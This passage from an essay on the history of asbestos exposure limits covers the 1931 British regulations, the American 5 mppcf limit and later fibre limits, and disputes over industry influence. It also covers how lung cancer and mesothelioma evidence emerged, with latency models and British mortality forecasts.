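Bartrip presents this as acceptance of Merewether's judgement, but the committee had changed it. Merewether wanted the air to be cleaner than it had been for the spinners he examined, more than a third of whom had fibrosis after 15 to 19 years. The committee treated ordinary flyer spinning as good enough, so factories could stay at the dust level he had wanted them to get below. This affected many people, because spinning and the related processes formed the largest group in this part of the industry, with about a third of the workers.

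The datum also set no fixed concentration that an inspector could enforce. He could compare a carding room with a spinning room, but the result would change if conditions in spinning changed. In practice, the agreements specified equipment, such as hoods, enclosures and fans, for each machine that was dustier than the datum. One advantage of this was that an inspector could see whether a hood was in place without measuring anything.

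The Trades Union Congress (TUC) did not see the proposals until April 1931, after the manufacturers had agreed to them. At a meeting in July, its delegates asked for the rules to cover every textile process, including flyer spinning. Duncan Wilson, the deputy chief inspector, considered this unnecessary and certain to provoke the employers. The unions did win changes on overalls and impermeable sacks. The employers also won a concession that allowed young people already working in the dustiest processes to stay.

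The final code took effect in March 1932 and had 17 regulations, 12 imposing duties on employers and 5 on workers. It covered the dustiest work in every factory that processed asbestos, but not occasional exposure or work on board ships. Price's half of the 1930 report had described contractors who employed a large outdoor staff to insulate boilers, pipes and engines on ships. When the TUC asked for compulsory exhaust ventilation in ship reconditioning, Wilson replied that it was impractical. The people who insulated ships therefore worked without the dust datum or exhaust ventilation.

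Historians disagree about the motives behind the code. Nick Wikeley argues that the manufacturers cooperated to protect their own interests and that the unions were presented with a deal already made. Bartrip answers that nobody involved complained of bad faith at the time, and that all sides sincerely believed ventilation would solve the problem. His strongest evidence is the view of Sir Thomas Legge, the TUC's medical adviser. Legge was willing to support bans, and had resigned as the government's senior medical inspector because ministers would not ban lead paint. Yet he too expected the rules to nearly eliminate asbestosis, and he saw no suitable substitute for asbestos.

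Bartrip is probably right about sincerity. Legge's support is good evidence that belief in control went well beyond the industry. But it is weak evidence that the datum was safe, because Legge had no information on long-serving spinners beyond what Merewether had published, which was discouraging.

### The American figure of 5 mppcf

The first influential numerical limit came from the US Public Health Service. *Asbestosis. Study of asbestosis in asbestos textile industry* (Dreessen, Dallavalle and colleagues, 1938) proposed a "tentative" limit of 5 million particles per cubic foot (mppcf) of total dust.

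Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, argue that the survey's own results told against the limit. Workers who breathed more than 5 mppcf clearly developed asbestosis. But the researchers also found early to moderate asbestosis in workers whose cumulative exposure was below 50 mppcf-years. Someone who works at exactly the limit soon exceeds that total:

5 mppcf × 10 years = 50 mppcf-years

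5 mppcf × 40 years = 200 mppcf-years

After ten years at the limit of 5 mppcf, a worker's total exposure equals the upper bound for a group in which the Public Health Service had already found disease. After forty years it is four times as high. Castleman and Ziem conclude from this, and from a 1935 survey by the Pennsylvania labour authorities, that workers would eventually develop asbestosis even below 5 mppcf. The arithmetic supports their conclusion if harm depends on total exposure. If the lungs clear dust faster at low concentrations, as Merewether thought, then 40 years at 5 mppcf may do less harm than 4 years at 50. The survey could not settle whether this was true, and it gave no grounds for assuming it.

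The limit also had no margin of safety, because it was set at the concentration above which the disease was plain to see. The committee that sets the ACGIH's threshold limit values (TLVs) claimed in the 1980s that it had traditionally used safety factors of 100 to 1,000 for substances that cause cancer. Even a factor of 10 would have lowered the 1938 limit to 0.5 mppcf.

The figure also caused problems when employers outside the textile industry used it. Merewether and Price had noted that in many other trades asbestos commonly made up no more than 20% of the dust. At 5 mppcf, a worker in such a trade might breathe 1 mppcf of asbestos or less, while someone in a carding room with the same reading breathed nearly 5. Even if the figure was too high for textile workers, it could have been tolerable where asbestos was a minor ingredient, and an employer could not tell from the reading alone which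 case applied.

### How a tentative figure lasted until 1970

The ACGIH adopted 5 mppcf in 1946, when its committee on limits began to publish annual reports, and listed the same figure every year through 1970. In *The Origin and Development of the Asbestos Threshold Limit Value*, Egilman and Reinert maintain that the limit was known to be inadequate when the ACGIH first proposed it, and that it drew severe criticism between 1946 and 1968. "Known" is a strong word, since the limit rested on one survey, but a committee that closely read the survey's published data on cumulative exposure had reason to doubt the limit from the start.

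According to Castleman and Ziem, executives and health staff at leading asbestos companies expressed doubts about the threshold limit value (TLV) in public and in private from the 1940s to the 1960s. In 1964, government and industry speakers criticised the TLV at a widely publicised conference of the New York Academy of Sciences. By that time, nearly half of American asbestos insulation workers were dying of asbestosis or occupational cancer, and their average exposure had been roughly at the TLV.

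In a 1968 notice to industry, the committee proposed keeping 5 mppcf for most kinds of asbestos but treating crocidolite separately because it causes mesothelioma. The draft stated that nobody could yet establish a safe limit for crocidolite and recommended that workers exposed to it wear helmets with their own air supply. The committee dropped the proposal before publishing that year's list. The notice shows that its members already knew a limit based on scarring might not protect against cancer, at least for one type of fibre.

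Part of the delay came from a lack of money, staff and data. The committee's members were volunteers who covered hundreds of substances, and even in the 1980s its budget was only $30,000 a year, most of which went on travel to meetings. Before 1971 no federal agency regulated hazards in American workplaces generally, and state agencies had few staff and little money. Companies held most of the data on exposure and illness and rarely shared it. Herbert Stokinger, who chaired the committee, called the chemical industry's contributions "pathetic" in 1969.

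Lack of data is a weaker excuse for the asbestos limit than for a limit on an obscure solvent. Researchers had published on asbestosis since the 1920s, and the British government had released figures in 1949 on lung cancer in people who died with asbestosis. The committee could have lowered the limit based on that evidence, or at least kept calling it "tentative" each year.

After Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, almost all of the ACGIH's 1968 list became enforceable federal law for most American workplaces. Volunteers had compiled the list as advice for hygienists. Governments in Europe, Japan and many developing countries also relied on its values.

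### The fibre limits

Regulators began to count fibres at about this time, and the limits fell quickly. The main steps were:

| Year | Body | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | ACGIH | 5 mppcf of total dust |
| About 1969 | British government | 2 f/ml for chrysotile |
| 1972 | NIOSH (recommendation) | 2 f/ml |
| 1972 | OSHA | 5 f/ml |
| 1974 | ACGIH | 5 f/ml |
| 1976 | OSHA | 2 f/ml |
| 1980 | ACGIH | 2 f/ml for chrysotile, 0.2 f/ml for crocidolite |
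| 1986 | OSHA | 0.2 f/ml for all types |
| By 2013 | ACGIH | 0.1 f/ml |

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the 1970 Act, inherited a limit of 12 f/ml and cut it to 5 f/ml with an emergency rule. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* records that OSHA's permanent standard of June 1972 kept the limit at 5 f/ml for four years, then lowered it to 2 f/ml in July 1976. NIOSH, the government's research institute, had wanted 2 f/ml from the beginning.

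For a time, Britain and the United States both accepted a limit of 2 f/ml. The limit was still meant to prevent asbestosis, and NIOSH stated in 1972 that it would. A worker exposed to 2 f/ml for 50 years accumulates 100 fibre-years per ml. The Public Health Service's 1938 survey, which measured particles rather than fibres, had found early cases somewhere below 50 mppcf-years. That total converts to 300 fibre-years per ml if one mppcf equals 6 f/ml, or 150 if it equals 3 f/ml. The limit of the 1970s was therefore much stricter than the old one, but its lifetime dose was not clearly below the range in which people had fallen ill.

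NIOSH had lost confidence in the 2 f/ml limit by 1976, but OSHA took longer. It held hearings in the summer of 1984 and collected more than 55,000 pages of testimony and comments. In its 1986 rule, OSHA concluded that people working at the existing limit of 2 f/ml still faced a significant health risk, and it lowered the limit to 0.2 f/ml. The new limit was still in force in 1993, according to *Occupational exposure to asbestos in the steel industry (1972–2006)*.

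The ACGIH mostly followed OSHA. It reached 5 f/ml two years after OSHA and 2 f/ml four years after OSHA. When OSHA lowered its limit to 0.2 f/ml for all asbestos, the ACGIH still allowed ten times as much chrysotile. This is surprising, since a private association can change a limit at a meeting, while a government agency has to hold hearings and defend its rules in court. The ACGIH did set a stricter limit for crocidolite in 1980, when OSHA had one limit for every type.

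### How far the limit fell

Comparing the limit of 1946 with the latest one is harder than it looks, because the two are in different units. A conversion factor of 6 was in use around 1970. *Banning Asbestos in New Zealand, 1936–2016, an 80-Year Long Saga* describes a government survey of 1969–70 that applied a TLV of 2 mppcf and treated it as 12 f/ml. This is probably also where OSHA's first figure of 12 f/ml came from. With the same factor:

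5 mppcf × 6 = 30 f/ml

30 f/ml ÷ 0.1 f/ml = 300

On that basis, the ACGIH's limit fell 300-fold between 1946 and 2013. A worker at the 1946 limit was exposed to as much asbestos in one day as in more than a year of shifts at the 2013 limit.

The factor of 6 is a rough average. Estimates for the Quebec mines and mills range from 3 to about 10. If those ratios also held at 5 mppcf, the old limit would be between 15 and 50 f/ml, and the limit would have fallen between 150-fold and 500-fold.

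Even that range may be too narrow for other industries. Quebec dust contained a lot of crushed rock, and textile dust contained cotton. Merewether and Price reported that most of the particles in airborne asbestos dust were 2 micrometres or less, too short for the modern method to count, so the ratio also depends on how finely a machine breaks up the fibre. A factory that met the 5 mppcf limit could have had anywhere from a few fibres to well over 50 per millilitre of air. The limit fell by a factor in the hundreds, but nobody can calculate the exact factor or convert an old reading from one workplace into a reliable dose.

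### The dispute over corporate influence

Castleman and Ziem mainly charge that companies had too much say in the TLVs. They searched the ACGIH's published justifications for its 1986 limits to find references to unpublished company letters, reports and telephone calls. They judged such material important for 89 substances, and it was the only basis for the limits on another 15. These 104 substances made up more than a sixth of the list. Castleman, Ziem and the New Jersey health department tried to obtain the documents but found well under half.

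They also found that from the early 1970s the committee gave employees of Dow and DuPont the main responsibility for reviewing chemicals that their own companies made. Officially, the employees were non-voting consultants. Hervey Elkins, a state official who had served on the committee for many years, complained in 1975 that industry representatives often recommended limits much higher than those their companies used in their own plants.

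The limit for vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, is a well-documented case of company influence. In 1966 the committee planned to lower it from 500 to 50 parts per million. Stokinger met 50 company representatives and heard that the new limit might be too low, and the committee postponed the change at a Dow scientist's suggestion. Researchers later found that the gas causes a rare liver cancer, and OSHA set its limit at 1 part per million.

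Asbestos is not among the 104 substances, and its limit came from a government survey that anyone could read. For asbestos, Castleman and Ziem rely instead on the committee's membership. Manfred Bowditch, a member in 1946 and 1947, worked for the Saranac Laboratory, which had research contracts with asbestos manufacturers. Arthur Vorwald, the laboratory's next director, served from 1951 to 1956 and in that time evaluated at least 30 cases of suspected or proven asbestosis and cancer, many of them for companies facing compensation claims. Paul Gross, a member from 1964 to 1983, consulted for the manufacturer Johns-Manville and in 1969 secretly passed drafts of a government report to three asbestos companies.

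These are serious conflicts of interest, and the committee had no rule requiring members to disclose them. They do not prove that the members kept the limit high. Castleman and Ziem do not cite minutes in which Bowditch, Vorwald or Gross argued against a lower figure, and the ACGIH refused them access to the minutes it held. Without those minutes, industry influence is a plausible reason the limit stayed at 5 mppcf for 24 years, but so are inertia and the difficulty of converting to a new counting method. Probably all three contributed. Influence is more credible because the committee did give way to industry on vinyl chloride, which also causes cancer.

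They acknowledge that their survey required judgement about whether an unpublished letter was "important" to a TLV, and that other experts would have produced a slightly different list. A limit based on company data was also not necessarily wrong. For many new chemicals, only the manufacturer had tested the substance or employed people who handled it, so the committee often had to choose between company data and no limit at all. The more serious problem is that outsiders could not check the data.

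The ACGIH defended itself largely by explaining what a TLV is for. Its *TLV/BEI Policy Statement*, which the board approved in March 1988, describes the values as guidelines or recommendations for the practice of industrial hygiene. The board objected to people using them without a hygienist's judgement or treating them as regulatory standards. A past chairman of the committee went further, remarking that in more than 40 years there had been no case of serious harm where exposures stayed at or below the TLVs.

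Asbestos is a strong counterexample to the chairman's claim. The 1938 survey found asbestosis at cumulative exposures that a worker at the limit would reach within ten years, and in 1986 OSHA found a significant risk at 2 f/ml, then the TLV for chrysotile. The board's argument is better, because a hygienist who knows that a number is provisional can aim well below it. But it is not an answer to the charge about conflicts of interest, and the board made it 18 years after Congress had written the values into law. Manufacturers also cited the values in court, arguing that a product was safe if its use was not expected to exceed the TLV.

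The association did change some of its practices. ACGIH's *Operations Manual* (2021) commits the committee to basing limits on peer-reviewed literature and "robust data summaries", and to keeping the process free of conflicts of interest. But Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, report that the association had earlier responded to their criticism by removing the citations to unpublished company data. If a limit stays the same after its source is removed, hygienists have a harder time judging how far to trust it.

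## How cancers that appear decades later escaped the early studies

Doctors had reported lung cancer in asbestos workers before the American limit of 5 mppcf existed, but the evidence built up slowly between 1935 and 1965. At each stage, experts could find a reason to think that dust control would prevent cancer too. Some of these reasons were fair at the time. Others relied on studies that ended too soon, or covered too few people, to find the cancers.

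### Lung cancer in people with asbestosis

In the mid-1930s a few pathologists, two of them in South Carolina, described lung cancers in workers with asbestosis. Reports like these can raise the suspicion that asbestos causes lung cancer, but confirming it requires a comparison between groups of people.

According to *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, three German papers and an Austrian review reported evidence of a link between asbestos and lung cancer in 1938. Two of the researchers, Nordmann and Sorge, called lung cancer the occupational cancer of asbestos workers and thought that about 12% of people with asbestosis might develop it. They also produced lung tumours in mice that inhaled chrysotile asbestos. In 1943 the German government made lung cancer compensable for anyone who also had asbestosis, however mild.

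German officials accepted the link between asbestos and lung cancer 12 years before a British study confirmed it. Their decision was not proof, because a government that has to decide whether to compensate a widow cannot wait for ideal evidence. The war does not fully explain why doctors elsewhere were slower to accept the link, because a British journal of abstracts summarised a German paper on asbestosis and lung cancer in 1944.

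British doctors still disagreed in the early 1950s. In *Carcinoma and Asbestosis of the Lung*, Owen (1951) repeated a colleague's complaint that there were too few asbestos workers and published cases for good statistics, and added a case of his own. The patient was a 39-year-old ship's steward who had earlier kept a greengrocer's shop for 15 years. He had chest pain and blood-stained fluid around one lung, and repeated tests for tuberculosis were negative. His doctors asked about earlier jobs only after they found asbestos bodies (fibres with an iron-rich coating) in material from his airway. He had worked in an asbestos factory in the East End of London for 12 months, about 20 years before. If his doctors had not happened to find the asbestos bodies, they would have recorded a lung cancer in a ship's steward, with no mention of his asbestos work.

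The British factory inspectorate was better able to count cancers because it kept files on deaths with asbestosis. Merewether released an early set of figures in 1949. Selikoff, Churg and Hammond (1964) quoted a later count from the chief inspector's report for 1955. Of 365 people who had died with asbestosis since 1924, 65 (17.8%) also had cancer of the lung or of the pleura, the lining of the chest. This is a high proportion, but the files covered only people with asbestosis, so nobody could tell from them whether asbestos also caused cancer in people without asbestosis.

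### Doll's study of 1955

Richard Doll, a British epidemiologist already known for his work on smoking, made the missing comparison. He studied 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years in the dusty parts of an asbestos factory in Rochdale, in northern England, and compared their deaths with the number expected from national death rates for men. He expected 15.4 deaths and found 39. Eleven men had died of lung cancer, compared with an expected 0.8. Microscopic examination confirmed all eleven cancers, and all eleven men also had asbestosis. Most of the other excess deaths were from lung and heart disease in men with asbestosis.

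The excess was very unlikely to be due to chance. If the men had had the ordinary risk, eleven or more lung cancers would occur in about one in a billion such studies. Eleven cases are too few to measure the excess precisely, and they are compatible with a true risk of about 7 to 25 times the national rate. Smoking could not explain an excess this large, since it raises the odds of lung cancer less than sixfold in the pooled studies, and many men in the comparison population smoked too.

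According to later accounts of the study, the factory's owner, Turner Brothers Asbestos, tried to stop Doll from publishing it. The Wellcome Collection's *Asbestos & Ca. L*, a file among Doll's papers, contains two drafts of the article, the referees' comments and his correspondence with Richard Schilling, the editor of the *British Journal of Industrial Medicine*. The file might contain evidence of any pressure on Doll or Schilling. If the company did try to stop publication, it failed, and the article appeared in 1955.

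The study was easier for the industry to accept because of when the men had started work. A man with 20 years' service in 1955 had started by 1935, and those who had died earlier had started earlier still. Many of them had therefore worked in the conditions that led to the 1931 regulations. A reader could accept every number in the article and still conclude that the cancers came from conditions that no longer existed.

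### Would preventing asbestosis have prevented the cancer?

The more important reason these findings did not change policy was that many doctors thought the cancer developed out of the scarring. If they were right, asbestos caused lung cancer only in people who already had asbestosis, and a limit that prevented asbestosis would prevent the cancer too.

Lung cancer in asbestos workers seemed to occur only alongside asbestosis, largely because of where doctors had looked. The autopsy reports of the 1930s described people with asbestosis, the German compensation rule required it, and all eleven of Doll's patients had it. But the pathologists were writing about asbestosis, and the inspectorate searched its files on asbestosis deaths, so neither could have found lung cancer in an asbestos worker without the disease.

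Doll did not choose his men because they had asbestosis, so his eleven cases are better evidence. How much better depends on how common asbestosis was among men with such long service. In Merewether's small group of workers with 20 years' service or more, 81% had fibrosis. If the same was true at Rochdale, and scarring had nothing to do with who developed cancer, the chance that all eleven patients would have asbestosis anyway is:

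0.81¹¹ ≈ 0.10

A one-in-ten coincidence is not very surprising. Autopsies also reveal milder scarring than Merewether could detect in living workers, which makes the coincidence even more likely. The eleven cases fit the theory that cancer grows out of scars, but they fit almost as well with the theory that heavy dust causes both diseases separately.

Even if the theory about scarring was right, the limits could protect workers from cancer only if they prevented asbestosis. The US Public Health Service's own survey had found asbestosis at total exposures that a worker at 5 mppcf reaches within ten years, so doctors had poor grounds for thinking that a worker at the limit was safe from cancer.

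In 1938 the theory was a reasonable working hypothesis, because doctors had seen the cancer only alongside asbestosis and had no figures on anyone else. By 1955 it had become an assumption that policy depended on, and testing it was slow. The best test was to follow people who had started work after the 1931 regulations, but a further study of the Rochdale factory, published in 1965, had only 198 men who had reached 20 years' service by 1961, and the researchers had not traced all of the workers. Experts who relied on the theory should have said that it was untested and that an answer was decades away.

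In 1991, Philip Enterline, an American epidemiologist, started a long argument with an article reviewing how medical opinion on asbestos and cancer changed between 1934 and 1965. Ehrlich and Myers (1992) commented on it in the same journal, and Schepers (1995), a former director of the Saranac Laboratory, objected when Enterline seemed to doubt that the laboratory's animal experiments had ever found cancer. This dispute matters for judging the doctors of the time because their published opinions depended on published evidence, and companies had withheld some of the animal results.

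Experts did disagree for most of the period in Enterline's title. Selikoff and his colleagues wrote in 1964 that some investigators still considered the earlier observations suggestive but not enough to establish an increase in lung cancer. That was a defensible view of the case reports, but it was much harder to defend after Doll's study, because anyone who didn't accept the excess he found had to find a serious fault in his method.

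### Mesothelioma and people who never worked with asbestos

Mesothelioma did not fit the theory about scarring. In 1960 Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand, working in South Africa, linked the disease to crocidolite. South Africa was an unusually good place to notice it because the country had mined asbestos for decades and, according to *The Association between the Histological Subtypes of Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure Characteristics*, was the only one to produce crocidolite, amosite and chrysotile on a large commercial scale. Some of the patients had lived near a mine but never worked in one.

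The cause of mesothelioma was easier to see because the disease is rare. *Projection of mesothelioma mortality in Britain using Bayesian methods* estimates that about one case per million people occurs each year without asbestos. A cluster of cases in a single mining district therefore needed an explanation.

Selikoff, Churg and Hammond reported in 1964 that American insulation workers had high rates of lung cancer and that several had died of mesothelioma. These men fitted insulation on building sites, where their exposure was intermittent. Researchers then followed about 17,800 members of the insulators' union from 1967 to 1979. *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers* (Peto, Seidman and Selikoff, 1982) reports 236 mesotheliomas among them up to the age of 80. Lung cancer was about four times as common as expected.

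In 1965 Newhouse and Thompson described mesothelioma patients in London who had never handled asbestos. Some had lived with an asbestos worker, and others had lived near a factory. Later studies found the same pattern. *Mortality from mesothelioma of the pleura during 1968-78 in England and Wales* attributes 67 mesothelioma deaths, 21 of them among women, to a factory at Barking, in east London. *Malignant pleural mesothelioma in Italy* reports that 34 of 94 women with the disease around Trieste and Monfalcone, in north-east Italy, had cleaned the work clothes of relatives who worked with asbestos.

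Defenders of controlled use had an answer to each of these findings. They blamed crocidolite for the disease in South Africa and argued that a government could restrict it and keep chrysotile, as the ACGIH's committee considered doing in 1968. They said the insulators and the Londoners had fallen ill from dust inhaled decades earlier, when conditions were worse. Relatives, they said, were at risk because workers went home in dusty clothes, which a factory laundry would prevent.

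Each of these answers gave up the original argument, though none was foolish, and the rule about work clothes later became part of Convention 162. A woman who shakes out her husband's overalls may never inhale enough dust to scar her lungs, so preventing asbestosis would not protect her from cancer. Workplace limits did not apply in her kitchen, and factory doctors did not examine her. The answer about crocidolite was also hard to check outside the mines. Peto and his colleagues noted that one group of English factory workers with many mesotheliomas had probably breathed all three commercial types of asbestos.

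### A model of the delay

To find out what determines when mesothelioma appears, Peto, Seidman and Selikoff compared insulators who had started the job at different ages. At any given number of years after first exposure, the death rate from mesothelioma was about the same whether a man had started young or in middle age. The disease therefore depended on the time since first exposure, not on ageing itself.

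Starting young is still far more dangerous. Peto and his colleagues estimated that, under the insulators' working conditions, about 15% of men who started at 20 would die of mesothelioma before age 80, compared with less than 1% of men who started at 50.

Risk assessors often use a version of the model that includes a ten-year delay. It appears, for example, in *Exposure to Amosite-Containing Ceiling Boards in a Public School in Switzerland*:

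yearly risk = K × f × [(t − 10)³ − (t − 10 − d)³]

Here t is the number of years since first exposure, d is the length of the exposure in years, f is the concentration in fibres per millilitre, and K is a constant for how potent the fibres are. The risk is zero for the first ten years. From year 10 to year 10 + d, the second term is zero, because the end of the exposure doesn't affect the risk until ten years later.

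The cubes come from adding up the risks from each year of exposure. If each year's risk starts ten years later and then grows with the square of time, the total is the difference between two cubes. Peto and his colleagues found that a square with a ten-year delay fitted the deaths in the first 15 years better than their simpler formula without a delay, and that the two fitted equally well after that.

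The US Environmental Protection Agency chose 10⁻⁸ as the value of K in 1986. Only four studies had good enough data to fit the model directly, according to a draft review of that work (EPA, 2008). Their values of K ranged from 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ for textile workers to 12 × 10⁻⁸ for workers at a cement factory in Ontario.

Take 1,000 people who work for 20 years at 2 f/ml, the American legal limit in the late 1970s. Twenty years after they start, the yearly risk for each of them is:

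10⁻⁸ × 2 × 10³ = 0.00002, or 0.02 per 1,000 workers

Fifty years after they start, it is:

10⁻⁸ × 2 × (40³ − 20³) = 0.00112, or 1.12 per 1,000 workers

Summing the yearly risks, and ignoring deaths from other causes, gives the total number of cases:

| Years since starting work | Yearly risk per 1,000 | Total cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 0.52 | 4 |
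| 50 | 1.12 | 12 |

When these workers finish their 20 years of exposure, the expected cumulative number of mesotheliomas among them is 0.05. Thirty years later it is 12, so more than 99% of the cases in the first 50 years appear after the exposure has ended.

The figure of 12 is uncertain, and would be more than ten times as high with the value of K from the Ontario factory. Some of the workers would also die of other causes first, so fewer cases would be seen. And the risk may not keep rising indefinitely. *Software for Apportionment of Asbestos-Related Mesotheliomas* describes a large study in which the rate of mesothelioma in the pleura levelled off 40 to 45 years after first exposure. But K changes only the height of the curve, so whatever its value, less than half of one percent of the cases in the first 50 years occur in the first 20.

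The agency used a different model for lung cancer, in which asbestos multiplies a person's existing risk by 1 + 0.01 × cumulative exposure, excluding the last ten years. For the same 1,000 workers, the multiplier is 1.2 at year 20 and reaches 1.4 at year 30. If 50 of them would have died of lung cancer anyway over their lifetimes, about 70 will. But lung cancer is rare in young adults. If two of the workers would have died of it by year 20, the multiplier raises this to at most 2.4, and no study of 1,000 people could detect the difference.

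### What a short study could not have seen

A researcher who followed workers at 2 f/ml for 20 years would need 20,000 workers to expect one mesothelioma. The early factories were much dustier, but the delay would still have hidden most of the disease. At 30 f/ml, roughly the old limit of 5 mppcf, the model predicts 0.75 cases per 1,000 workers by year 20. If all of the roughly 2,200 British workers in Merewether's estimate had spent 20 years at 30 f/ml, one or two would have developed mesothelioma by the end, and few doctors would have recognised the tumour.

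Merewether's own survey had no real chance of finding mesothelioma. Of the 363 workers in his results, 230 had been in the trade for less than ten years and so had no risk under the model. The survey also missed people too ill to work, and mesothelioma usually kills within a year of diagnosis. Any factory survey would have missed someone like Owen's steward, who left after 12 months and fell ill many years later.

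During the Second World War, the US Navy and the Maritime Commission surveyed workers at four shipyards. They found three cases of asbestosis among the men who covered pipes, all with estimated exposures above 5 million particles per cubic foot, and concluded that the job was safe below that level. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* points out that the great majority of the workers had less than five years' exposure. That was too short for much asbestosis or any mesothelioma to have appeared. The survey showed that few of these men had become ill so far, which did not establish that the job was safe.

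The crocidolite mine at Wittenoom shows how misleading the first decades can be, even when exposure is very heavy. The first mesothelioma in a former worker was identified in November 1960 and the second only in October 1969, after the mine had closed. *Malignant mesotheliomas in former miners and millers of crocidolite at Wittenoom* reports 329 cases by the end of 2008. A study that stopped in 1968 would have found one case, which researchers could easily have called a coincidence.

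So the early researchers do not deserve blame for failing to find mesothelioma. But they could have known that cancers from other industrial causes take many years to develop, and that studying workers with only a few years' service could not show whether asbestos was safe. For the same reason, nobody could have judged the effect of the 1931 regulations on mesothelioma until the 1970s.

The British register of mesothelioma deaths has complete figures only from 1968, when it recorded 153 deaths. By 2001 the yearly number had risen to 1,848.

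### British forecasts and what happened

In *Continuing increase in mesothelioma mortality in Britain* (1995), Julian Peto and three colleagues used the register to forecast deaths from the disease. They found that death rates rose similarly with age in every generation of men, although some generations had higher rates throughout. They assumed that younger men would follow the same pattern as they aged, and forecast that deaths among men would peak at 2,700 to 3,300 a year around 2020.

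Peto and his colleagues also worked out a low case, in which part of the recorded increase came from doctors getting better at recognising the disease. If better diagnosis explained growth of 20% every five years, and had now stopped improving, the peak would be only 1,300 male deaths a year, around 2010. In November 1995 a minister told Parliament that there might be between 1,000 and 3,200 male deaths a year in 30 years' time (Hansard, 1995).

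By the early 2000s, the main forecast of mesothelioma deaths no longer matched the recorded deaths. Hodgson, McElvenny and colleagues (2005), in *The expected burden of mesothelioma mortality in Great Britain*, found that from the 1990s death rates in some later generations were rising more slowly with age than the old model predicted. They replaced that model with one that tied deaths to the rise and fall of asbestos exposure over the century. They predicted that deaths, including those of women, would peak at 1,950 to 2,450 a year between 2011 and 2015.

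The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Britain, publishes the official count. Its latest edition, the Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026), allows a comparison:

| Forecast | Predicted peak per year | Actual average per year, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1995, main forecast | 2,700–3,300 men, around 2020 | 2,091 men |
| 1995, low case | 1,300 men, around 2010 | 2,091 men |
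| 2005 | 1,950–2,450 men and women, 2011–2015 | 2,508 men and women |

Even the lower end of the main 1995 forecast was about 30% above the average number of male deaths. The low case was much too low, so better diagnosis cannot have explained as much of the increase as that case assumed. The 2005 forecast came closest, though deaths over the decade averaged slightly more than the top of its range. In 2024 there were 2,146 deaths, 1,771 of them among men, and the number is falling.

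The 2005 forecast got the peak roughly right but will probably prove too low over the longer term. Hodgson and colleagues expected about 65,000 deaths between 2002 and 2050. The Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma mortality statistics by geographical area for Great Britain, 2026* (2026) lists 47,281 deaths from 2005 to 2024. That is 73% of the predicted total, with 26 years of the forecast period left. At around 2,000 deaths a year, the count would pass 65,000 in the early 2030s.

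Many of these people never worked in an asbestos factory. By 1995 Peto and his colleagues had found from death certificates that building workers, especially plumbers, gas fitters, carpenters and electricians, were the largest group at high risk. A later British study, cited by the Health and Safety Executive, attributed about 46% of mesotheliomas among men born in the 1940s to building work, and 17% to carpentry alone. The factory surveys of the 1930s could not have detected this, since most of the men were not yet born and the insulation board that harmed many of them came into wide use later.

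Hodgson and colleagues pointed out that their forecast relied on deaths up to 2001, which gave almost no information about what people had inhaled since about 1980. They had to assume that exposure in 2000 was 4% of its peak. This assumption hardly affects the predicted peak in deaths but considerably affects the number predicted after it. Cancer Research UK's *Mesothelioma deaths to peak by 2015* (2005), which reported the forecast, quoted Peto on the assumption that exposure had become negligible: "it won't be clear from the statistics for thirty years."

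He and his colleagues were then starting to examine lung samples from young men who had had surgery for a collapsed lung. Counting the asbestos fibres in a sample measures past exposure without waiting for anyone to fall ill. The Health and Safety Executive reports that the amount of asbestos in people's lungs fell steadily from those born in 1945 to those born in 1965, closely matching the fall in their mesothelioma rates up to age 50. The amount was lower still in people born later, whose mesothelioma rates are not yet known.

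## Whether any dose is safe and whether chrysotile is different

Nobody has shown that any dose of asbestos is free of cancer risk. Nobody has measured the harm from very small doses either, so regulators have to estimate it from people who breathed far more dust. For chrysotile, the estimate depends heavily on which group of workers they use, because textile workers have had many more cancers per fibre than miners.

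### Estimating risk at low doses

Epidemiologists work out the average cumulative exposure of a group of heavily exposed workers, count how many more cancers the group had than expected, and divide the excess by the exposure. The result is a slope, the added risk for each fibre-year per ml. They then usually assume that the slope stays the same down to zero exposure. Under this no-threshold model, halving the dose halves the added risk, and any dose above zero adds some risk.

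The EPA's older assessment, which covers all types of asbestos, gives a "unit risk" of 0.23 per f/ml. This means that someone who breathed 1 f/ml continuously for a lifetime would have about a 23% chance of getting lung cancer or mesothelioma from it. City air with 100 fibres per cubic metre contains 0.0001 f/ml, so the estimated lifetime risk is:

0.23 × 0.0001 = 0.000023, or 23 in a million

At that rate, a city of 10 million people would have 230 extra cancers over its residents' lifetimes. If 5% of residents die of lung cancer anyway, that is 500,000 deaths, and no study could detect the extra ones. Even the extra mesotheliomas would be hard to separate from the about 800 that would occur without asbestos.

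Under the no-threshold model, the harm from a dose can therefore be too small to measure. IERF quotes an EPA estimate from the 1980s that a ban on asbestos shingles would save 0.32 lives, at a cost of $72–106 million per life. The appeals court that threw out the EPA's ban remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people as the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

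Workplace exposures are thousands of times higher than those in city air. The table below estimates how many of 1,000 people would die of lung cancer or mesothelioma caused by 45 years of work at each of three concentrations. The first results column uses the EPA's 1986 models, for someone who starts work at 20 and is followed to 80. The other two take lung cancer slopes from *Fiber burden and asbestos-related diseases*, which reviews earlier analyses, and mesothelioma slopes from those Case and colleagues list for North Carolina textile workers and Quebec miners. All three columns assume that 50 of the 1,000 would die of lung cancer without asbestos.

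| Concentration | EPA's 1986 models | Textile slopes | Mining slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 f/ml | 76 | 43 | 2 |
| 0.2 f/ml | 7.6 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 f/ml | 3.8 | 2.2 | 0.1 |

These figures are rough, and the first column is somewhat too high because it ignores deaths from other causes. The gap between the last two columns matters more. At 2 f/ml, the limit at which OSHA found a significant risk in 1986, the textile slopes give about 20 times as many deaths as the mining slopes.

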